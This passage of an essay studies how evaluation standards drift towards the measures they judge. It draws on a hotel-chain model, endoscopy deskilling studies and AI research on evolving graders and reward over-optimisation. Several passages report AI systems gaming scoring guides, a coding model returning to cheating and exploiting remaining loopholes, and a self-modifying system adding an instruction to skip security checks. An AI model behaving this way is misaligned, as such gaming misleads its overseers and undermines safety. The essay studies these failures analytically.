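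Real measures keep acquiring new errors, for instance as receptionists find new ways to coach guests. Suppose one new error arrives each period. With a fixed standard, the true error settles at about 3.3, where managers fix errors as fast as they arrive. With the moving standard, the error managers perceive settles at 2, but they get used to another 0.4 errors every period, so the true error keeps growing by that amount.

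### Evaluation criteria that evolve with the work

Researchers can observe a standard moving in some AI systems that improve by writing and revising *skills*, which are reusable instructions for particular kinds of task. Such a system needs a metric to decide which skills to keep, but a reliable one may not exist for tasks such as writing reports. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore let the metric evolve along with the skills. They built the metric from small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. Their search for a good combination of detectors favoured those that agreed with ten fixed reference items, or anchors, and also used the consensus on unlabelled outputs. They kept a further set of anchors out of the search and used it as an audit.

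With the anchors in place, the method achieved 88–110% of the improvement that the same skill-building process achieved using correct answers or the best available scoring guide, across programming, database queries and report writing. When Zhang and colleagues removed the anchor safeguards, the metric collapsed into what they call a "vacuous detector", presumably one that no longer usefully separates good work from bad. Removing the procedure that manages the detectors' lifecycle did not cause this collapse, so the anchors seem to have kept the metric informative.

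This fits the feedback account. Without a fixed reference, a metric and the work it assesses can come to agree because the metric stops detecting faults. The experiment doesn't test the formula, though, and its metric never had a purpose that could be forgotten. It shows only that one kind of evolving standard needed a fixed reference to stay stable.

A standard can also change along with the work when a model reviews itself. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeatedly trained models on programs the models had written. In each round, a review policy helped select 5,000 programs for the next round of training. Some policies used fixed criteria independent of the model, while others let the current model judge its own programs. Useful review could slow the decline in quality, but self-review could become self-confirming. The researchers also proved that if a model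 is inclined enough to accept its own work, training with self-review amounts to training with no review.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites Song and colleagues' work as evidence that a model's reviews can become more favourable while its code gets worse. In the hotel model's terms, the perceived error falls as the true error rises. Song and colleagues ran their main experiments on a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, but they also checked their results on three other model families.

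A late check can still reveal the problem if the standard is fixed. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, trained a small model to write programs, choose the better of two programs and repair faulty ones. Between the first and sixth rounds, its pass rate on the training problems rose from 59% to 70%. On a separate benchmark of 164 problems, its success rate fell from 79.9% to 77.4%, slightly below its 79.6% before training. That fall is about four problems in a single run, so it could be chance. But training had not changed the benchmark's tests, so anyone could repeat the comparison a year later and get an equally clear answer.

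### More data does not restore a lost error signal

A standard that has moved towards the measure errs in one direction, by counting failures as successes. *The Blind Curator* (2026) examines why such errors matter more than ordinary noise, using AI agents that discard skills after seeing them fail. The researchers deliberately corrupted the verdicts of a deterministic grader. The agents still discarded bad skills when errors were equally common in both directions. But when the grader recorded failures as passes, they stopped doing so beyond a sharp threshold, and no amount of data could make up for it.

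As a simplified example, suppose an agent discards any skill that fails more than 20% of the time, and one of its skills fails half the time. If the grader wrongly passes 70% of the failures, the agent records a failure rate of 15% and keeps the skill. Further trials make it more certain of the 15%. A hotel chain that responds to doubts about its survey by collecting more responses has the same problem.

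The loss may not show in overall results either. In *The Blind Curator*, work quality fell only where the corrupted verdicts also left the agents with too little to build new skills from. Elsewhere, quality held steady even though the agents could no longer discard bad skills. An institution could similarly lose its ability to correct mistakes well before its results got worse, and discover this only when it next made a serious mistake.

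Rankings can also stay correct when the measure is inadequate. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) tested two deliberately inadequate graders for AI programming agents. One read only the agent's own account of its work, and the other compared the agent's code with the task description but had no reference solution. Both ranked the agents correctly, but their scores clustered between 0.90 and 1.00. The graders could still have helped someone choose between agents, but they would have revealed very few failures to fix. A hotel chain that only compares its hotels with one another could stop noticing failures in the same way.

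### Losing people who can tell

In the model, the same managers stay and gradually change their standard. But an organisation can also lose its error signal because people lose a skill or leave.

Evidence on lost skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and some now use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

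The review found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss. The study that did find one did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before using AI and in 30.0% after its removal.

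Among the six experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%. The odds ratio, unadjusted for differences between patients, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). So a fall as large as the Polish one, where the adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, looks unlikely in this group, although the two studies counted different things. The trial provides weaker evidence about inexperienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. Together, the studies give reason to worry about loss of skill, but they don't establish it.

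Even if the Polish finding is right, it isn't goal substitution, because a doctor who misses an adenoma still wants to find it. The finding matters because that doctor is also best placed to notice when the AI misses one. Chen and colleagues found a similar link in AI judges between being able to solve a problem and being able to mark answers to it. Medicine has another check, since some missed adenomas later become cancers, but that evidence can take years to arrive.

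An organisation can also lose the ability to recognise a better measure through staff turnover, even if no individual loses it. Suppose 80% of the hotel chain's managers can recognise bad service behind a high score. Each year a fifth of all managers leave, and the chain promotes replacements from its top-scoring hotels. If only 10% of the replacements have this ability, the proportion of managers who have it falls to about 33% after five years and 18% after ten. These figures are invented, and it is unclear how strongly real employers select people in this way, but the mechanism is plausible wherever promotion depends on the score.

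Reversing this would be slow. If the chain went back to hiring people as able as the original managers, it would need another five years to reach 60%. It would also struggle to find them, because four in five of the managers who interview candidates could not tell which ones were able. They might well prefer candidates who talk fluently about raising the score. A chain whose survey had merely drifted would not have this problem, because its interviewers could ask about a badly handled stay and recognise a good answer.

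### Losing the records

A chain that equates service with the score has little reason to keep complaint letters, inspection reports or incident logs. Once it throws them away, a later investigator may be unable to find out what the chain used to count as a bad stay, even if everyone wants to know.

Keeping only part of a record can do similar damage. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), AI judges of computer code tend to be too generous, giving too much credit for tidy names and helpful comments and too little weight to defects that matter when the program runs. The researchers could measure this generosity only where both the AI judge and a person had given a numerical score. Their other tests recorded only a pass or a fail, which could not show how much too lenient a judge was. If the hotel chain keeps only the word "satisfactory" for each stay, it will likewise be unable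 to tell how much too generous a rating was.

Pu and colleagues review research on models trained on generated data in place of earlier data. Rare patterns can drop out of the training material, and theoretical work suggests that rarer patterns disappear sooner. Anyone who later uses that material to diagnose the model's weaknesses can then miss the failures those patterns would have revealed. Similarly, a hotel chain that keeps only a few "typical" letters from each year would lose its most unusual complaints, perhaps including one about a guest who fell ill at night and could not get help.

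### How an outsider can end substitution suddenly

An outsider can still reverse substitution. Once the standard in the hotel model has finished moving, managers perceive no errors, but a newspaper reporter who books rooms at random would still find four bad stays in every 100. If the publicity forces the chain to accept the reporter's standard, *s* returns to 0 and the perceived error jumps from 0 to 4 in a single period. Managers might think service had suddenly collapsed, although nothing in the hotels had changed.

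A scandal of this kind could end substitution faster than a chain usually repairs a drifting survey. Managers who agree about good service can still argue for years about how to word a survey question, but a front-page photograph of a filthy bath gives everyone a reason to act. Substitution is harder to reverse in the sense that people inside the institution no longer get the signal that would prompt them to try. How long it lasts then depends largely on when an outsider looks and whether the institution has to listen.

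Zhang and colleagues made a quick correction of this sort on a small scale. Their agents had evolved skills that gamed the scoring guide for reports. An independent judge caught the problem, and the researchers repaired the metric with a single detector. Afterwards, a judge that considered the task preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner. The repair was easy partly because the researchers had never treated the scoring guide as the goal, so they believed the independent judge.

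An institution that has substituted the score for the goal may not recognise a better measure. Its managers can dismiss a reporter whose findings contradict the score as unlucky or hostile, just as a school superintendent might dismiss an audit test because the official scores keep rising.

Accepting the outside standard once may not be enough either. If managers keep getting used to errors at the same rate, they will fix 60% of the four bad stays and accept the rest, leaving a true error of 1.6. A second scandal would reduce it to 0.64. Each exposure reduces the error, but the chain doesn't eliminate it until *a* falls to zero.

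What people or systems learned under a bad measure can also outlast it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an AI system that could rewrite its own instructions. Some of its test tasks used certificates that would fail a normal security check, and the system added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further development on clean tests. Similarly, after retraining, Beigi's coding model returned to cheating much sooner than it had first learned to cheat.

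### Drift can cost more to repair

People can still see that something is wrong when a metric drifts, but that doesn't make the problem easy to correct. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) gives examples from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle simulated customer-service requests. Rescoring the same stored records changed the results by between −7 and +2.5 points on airline tasks, and by as much as −82 points on telecom tasks, because the second scoring either applied new criteria or rebuilt the simulated environment without the simulated customer's tools.

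In another archive, records included actions that the agent had never taken. To check an agent's result, the grader replayed the correct actions in the environment the agent had used, and the software added those actions to the agent's record. This affected 68% of 2,334 airline records. Anyone using the archive to study an agent's behaviour could have credited the agent with the grader's actions.

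The people who run such benchmarks may know what they want to measure and still face months of work, or find that they can't recover the original evidence. Redefining the kilogram took decades and some difficult physics, although metrologists always knew what they wanted from a unit of mass. But a small hotel chain that had substituted its score for good service might recover within a year under a new owner who cared about service. Substitution removes the motive for a repair, which can matter more than how hard the repair is, but that doesn't mean every case of substitution does more harm than every case of drift.

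### When a moving standard helps

Judges can also learn, although the hotel model assumes that a standard can only move towards the measure. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system in which one AI component sets tasks, another solves them, and a third, which adapts as the solver improves, judges the answers. On an outside benchmark, the judge's accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, with the largest gain on hard comparisons, in which the better answer is plainer and the worse one more elaborate. The researchers could tell that the judge's standard had moved closer to the target property because the benchmark had stayed the same.

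Freezing a standard can even do harm. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) studied a system that uses a scoring guide to diagnose an AI agent's weaknesses and then revises the software around the agent. The agent averaged 53.7 on unseen tasks when the guide evolved along with that software, 45.8 with no guide, and 44.4 with the original guide frozen. The gap between the last two is small, but the frozen guide was clearly worse than the evolving one.

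This result is compatible with Zhang's experiment, in which the evolving guide was a tool for finding weaknesses and the unseen tasks provided a separate test of whether the agent had improved. Similarly, a hotel chain could rewrite its inspection checklist every year without losing its standard, as long as it also checked the inspectors' verdicts against something the checklist did not influence, such as refund claims for broken showers.

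A fixed standard can also become harder to apply. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that each new release of an AI agent changes the outputs that a frozen judge assesses, so the judge's error rate can change even though the judge has not. A manager who still has the 2011 standard might spot an uncleaned room at once but not know what to look for when an app replaces the reception desk. The perceived error would then be smaller than the true error even with *a* = 0.

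Finally, every manager in the model has the same standard. In a real chain, one night manager might still recognise all four bad stays long after the others have stopped. Whether the chain counts four errors or none would then depend on who reads that manager's log.

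## What has brought an outside standard back

If a hotel chain has even one night manager who still recognises a bad stay, it has the start of a remedy. Once the two tests indicate goal substitution, head office should first find someone like this, then make sure that person hears about failures, and only then change the survey.

Replacing the survey first, though it is the visible fault, can fail because the people choosing the new one may judge it by the wrong standard. Suppose that 10 of 100 high-scoring stays were bad, and head office tries two new surveys on all 100. Survey A flags 8 of the bad stays and 5 good ones. Survey B flags 1 bad stay and no good ones. By the chain's original standard, A makes 7 mistakes (2 missed failures and 5 false alarms) and B makes 9. But managers who believe that all 100 stays were good will count 13 false alarms against A and only 1 against B. They will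 choose B, which misses 9 of the 10 bad stays that the old survey missed.

People and systems that have learned to pursue one score can also learn to pursue the next. After Beigi and colleagues closed some of their coding model's loopholes, the model turned to the one that still raised its score.

Setting up a way to report failures before finding someone who can judge them is a smaller mistake, but it wastes effort, because a manager who equates service with the score will read the forwarded complaints and still record those stays as successes.

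This order applies to cases of substitution. If managers pass the first test, the chain already has the judges it needs and can start on the channel or the survey. The case for the order also rests on reasoning like this, because none of the experiments below compares one order with another.

### Letting people's judgement count

The best evidence on people comes from accounting experiments. In 2013, Choi and colleagues found that managers were less prone to surrogation if they had helped select the strategy that the measures represented. Deliberating about the strategy is a large part of selecting one, but by itself it did not detectably reduce surrogation. Choi and colleagues conclude that making the choice appears both necessary and sufficient. "Necessary" is too strong as a general claim, because they had reduced surrogation a year earlier by paying managers on several measures. The claim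 makes more sense if it only compares choosing a strategy with discussing one.

This gives the hotel chain a reason to doubt that an away day will help if managers discuss what good service means and then go back to a strategy head office has picked.

Bentley's chess experiment suggests something similar. According to Strategic Finance, every player wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, and the groups differed only in whether the boss who shared out their bonus would see the explanations. Bentley compared bets on games where one side led mainly in pieces with bets on games where the lead was mainly in position. In one pair, a chess program rated the leads almost equal, at 4.34 and 4.36, but counting pieces alone gave 4 and 0. An experienced player should bet about the same on both.

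Players whose explanations went unread began to favour the piece count when they bet for the boss, and still favoured it when they went back to betting for themselves. Players whose boss saw the explanations bet much as they had at the start. So writing down one's reasons was not enough, just as deliberation was not enough in the other experiment. In both cases, what worked was giving people's judgement consequences. But the two designs are very different, and failing to detect an effect of deliberation doesn't prove there is none.

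A third experiment let managers change the measures. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* used a two-by-two design, varying whether the measurement system was flexible and how quickly the business environment changed, and asked participants to make decisions about product innovation. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment changed faster and when investing in one thing meant giving up another. The researchers, quoted in UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, explain that being invited to ask whether the measures still fit reminds managers that measures and strategy are different. For example, a car maker that counts new features might let its managers add a measure of after-sales service once customers begin to want it.

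That explanation is plausible, but Choi's result on deliberation suggests that the power to change the measure may matter in addition to the reminder. But managers who already equate service with the score could use that power to add whatever their hotels score well on, so the chain should find a judge who can veto bad changes before granting it.

Involvement can also bias how people search for evidence. In a thesis experiment that tracked participants' eye movements as they evaluated a company's performance data, Panggabean found that people who had been involved in introducing the measurement system searched the data in a motivated way. Managers who choose a strategy may remember what it was for and still look hardest for signs that it is working. Panggabean also studied a devil's advocate as a countermeasure, which in a hotel chain would take little more than an afternoon of one sceptical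 manager's time.

### From an hour in the laboratory to ten years in the job

Because the measure was new to the participants, these experiments mostly show how to prevent surrogation, not how to reverse it. The last phase of the chess experiment comes closest to testing a reversal, and the bias remained after the incentive ended. Strategic Finance infers that such a bias is very hard to remove in real organisations. A phase of ten more chessboards can't establish that, but it suggests that cancelling the bonus may not be enough.

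A session of about an hour also leaves out most of what keeps a habit going, such as promotions, colleagues who share the habit and the departure of people who don't. But a hotel manager with ten years' experience has seen thousands of guests, while a participant in an experiment may know the business only from a page of instructions. The manager has more to unlearn but also more knowledge to draw on, and we can't tell from the experiments which matters more.

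There is some evidence that brief training can carry over to a different setting. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students a single training session that reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The students also solved a business case without being told that it tested the training. Because of ordinary variation in the timetable, some solved the case before the training and some after, and those already trained made better decisions. This answers the objection that such training works only while something reminds people of the bias. But the study tested confirmation bias, not surrogation, and these students had no ten-year habit of relying on a particular score.

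It is therefore clearer which strategies are worth trying in a real organisation than what effects they are likely to have. A chain could introduce written reports that regional directors have to read, starting in half of its regions. It could give the first test to managers in every region before the change and again a year later.

### Repairing the grader and then the model

Developers of AI systems can run such trials more quickly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the main model to score highly with it. They often repeat the cycle, collecting new judgements on the latest answers each time. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this. A much larger reward model stood in for the human judges, so the researchers could always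 check how well the answers matched the simulated judges' preferences.

The repeated judgements narrowed the gap between the proxy and the simulated human preferences, though most methods gained little after the third round and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping every earlier judgement worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample.

The main model was harder to repair. The most reliable method was to restart it from its original state in each round, though this discards anything useful it learned in earlier rounds. When the researchers instead continued from the latest version, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though its reward model was being trained on fresh judgements. Moving the model part of the way back to its original state improved results steadily on average but did not fix the worst cases.

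A chain can't restart its managers. The nearest equivalent is to recruit and train some people away from the score. The simulation also assumes that an outside standard has already been found, because its stand-in for human judgement never changed. It shows that repeatedly correcting a measure can work when such a standard is available, so finding one comes first.

### Replacing evaluators without losing the standard

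A permanent judge has drawbacks too, since a better one may come along. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for letting judges improve without letting them redefine what counts as an improvement. The paper describes a search in which AI agents produce edited versions of their own code. Some agents write papers, proofs or programs, others evaluate that work, and both can improve.

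The search runs in stages, and a single frozen evaluator grades all the work within each stage. Meanwhile, challenger evaluators judge a fixed set of cases whose correct verdicts come from outside the search, such as human marks for olympiad proofs or real decisions to accept or reject research papers. At the end of the stage, a challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on those cases.

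To keep the comparison cautious, each candidate's score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution, where *S* and *F* are the numbers of anchor cases it has judged correctly and incorrectly. This is roughly a level that its true accuracy probably exceeds. An incumbent with 80 correct verdicts out of 100 scores about 0.73. A challenger with 9 out of 10 has a better record but scores only about 0.64, so it would have to judge more cases before it could replace the incumbent.

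When a challenger replaces the current evaluator, the system erases every score that depended on the old one, because otherwise the search would combine scores based on two different standards. It keeps the papers and programs so the new evaluator can grade them when needed. It also keeps results that never depended on the old evaluator, such as whether a program passed its tests.

The most relevant results come from runs in which Iacob and colleagues switched off parts of the mechanism. When they never replaced the paper reviewer, it ended up accepting all 75 papers that the AI writer produced for validation. Its verdicts on the externally labelled papers were right about 78% of the time, compared with 91–95% in the runs that allowed replacement, though the higher figures have wide margins of error. When they allowed replacement but didn't erase old scores, outdated evidence accumulated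 and replacements eventually stopped. The reviewer in that run was still about 93% accurate, so erasure seems to matter more for keeping the search responsive than for the accuracy of any one reviewer.

The main results are encouraging but less decisive. On 28 difficult programming tasks, the best agent found with an evolving reviewer solved 82.1% and the best one found without it solved 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks. On a larger set of 166 tasks, they solved 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three. AI-written papers improved more clearly. At a similar search cost, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the new system's papers and 21.8% of the papers from a system with a fixed reviewer. Excluding the one reviewer that came from the new system itself, the figures are 42% and 26%. However, no human expert read the papers, and a higher acceptance rate from AI reviewers may not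 mean the papers were better.

Iacob and colleagues also found that the fixed system's reviewer accepted AI-written papers between 1.4 and 1.9 times as often as human ones. To correct this, they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting the AI papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of AI papers and 32% of human ones. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the lenient reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two sets of papers are equally good, which nobody had established. The method also rewards rejecting a good AI paper as much as a bad one.

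The researchers say the main limit is the anchor. If it is weak, noisy or biased, evaluators can drift from stage to stage while appearing to improve. A good anchor keeps evaluators accurate but confines them to its own boundary between good and bad, so progress beyond that boundary has to come from something else.

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) relies much less on an anchor. Its system alternately revises an agent and its grader, using the agent's work, the grader's reports and current practices found on the web. It uses labelled cases only to select the best versions and decide when to stop. Both the agent and the grader improved on four benchmarks, and performance was comparable even without the labelled cases. In Zhang's experiment, by contrast, a metric collapsed once the researchers removed its anchors. The difference may be that *DUET* limits the size of each revision and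 lets the grader inspect the files that the agent produces, which gives it outside evidence. An evolving grader may not need an anchor to stay useful over a run of this kind, though the researchers still needed labelled cases to check that it had.

Their alternation is worth copying in any case. They change only one of the two at a time because changing both would make it hard to tell what effect each change had. A hotel chain that retrains its managers and replaces its survey in the same month will have the same difficulty.

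### Choosing among the remedies

A hotel chain has four main ways to bring back an outside standard. It can hire outside judges. It can keep some practice unmeasured, for instance by running five hotels without the survey and training new managers there. It can return to archived judgements, such as old complaint letters, or it can build an anchor and check today's judges against it. The comparison in the table is inferred from how each one works, because the experiments above did not measure their costs or how long they last.

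| Remedy | Cost | How soon the measure captures it | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside judges | Moderate, and recurs every year | Within a few years, or sooner if they see the scores or rely on the chain for work | People fail the first test |
| Unmeasured practice | High, because head office loses comparable figures and may miss problems | Slowly, unless head office starts to rank those hotels or moves in staff trained on the score | People fail the first test and the chain needs a supply of new judges |
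| Archived judgements | Low if the records survive | The records stay the same, but readers may come to dismiss them | People fail both tests, or dispute what the measure was for |
| Anchor | Moderate at first, then low | As soon as people or systems train on its cases | People pass the first test but may be changing their standard, or the chain is choosing new judges |

None of these is enough when people pass the first test but fail the second, because an outside judge who sees only the comments the survey software forwards will miss the same failures the managers miss.

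Capture depends partly on how long a judge stays. Suppose that each year an inspector gets used to a fifth of the errors they still notice, the rate in the earlier hotel model. If none of the errors are corrected, the inspector will still notice 64% of them after two years but only 33% after five. Replacing inspectors every two years would keep them more alert, though each new one would need time to learn the trade. The replacements should come from outside the chain, not from its top-scoring hotels.

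An anchor can also fail because it is itself a measure, which people can game. If the chain promotes managers for judging the same 100 files correctly, the answers will soon circulate. Iacob and colleagues guard against this by dividing their labelled cases into three sets. The agents that edit code can learn from the first, a second is used to choose which agents and evaluators to keep, and nobody uses the third until the search is over. The chain could likewise keep one set of files for training, one for choosing inspectors and a sealed set for checking whether the whole effort has worked.

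### Testing again with new cases

To find out whether a remedy worked, the tester repeats both tests with cases nobody has seen. Managers who practised on the old files may remember the answers or have learned that the hotel with the broken shower is always the worse one.

Suppose a manager chose the better hotel in 18 of 40 pairs before the remedy and in 29 of 40 new pairs a year later. The improvement of 11 is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the new pairs may be easier, so the tester should also give them to managers in regions still waiting for the remedy. Staggering the remedy across regions, much as the timetable staggered the training in Sellier and colleagues' study, provides that comparison without permanently denying anyone the remedy. The retest should also come unannounced, months after the training, because a manager who has just left a workshop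 on good service will still have it in mind.

For the second test, the tester plants new failures, including kinds that the training never covered. If managers now log 33 of 50 bad stays, compared with 4 before, and still log few of the 50 good stays, the channel has improved. If they catch the uncleaned rooms but miss the unfamiliar failures, they have probably just learned a longer checklist.

Head office should expect its ordinary reports to look worse at first, as managers begin to log bad stays that they used to count as successes. A director who thinks the longer incident log means the remedy has failed may cancel the remedy just as it begins to work. No one's bonus should depend on the retest, because managers would then have a new score to target.
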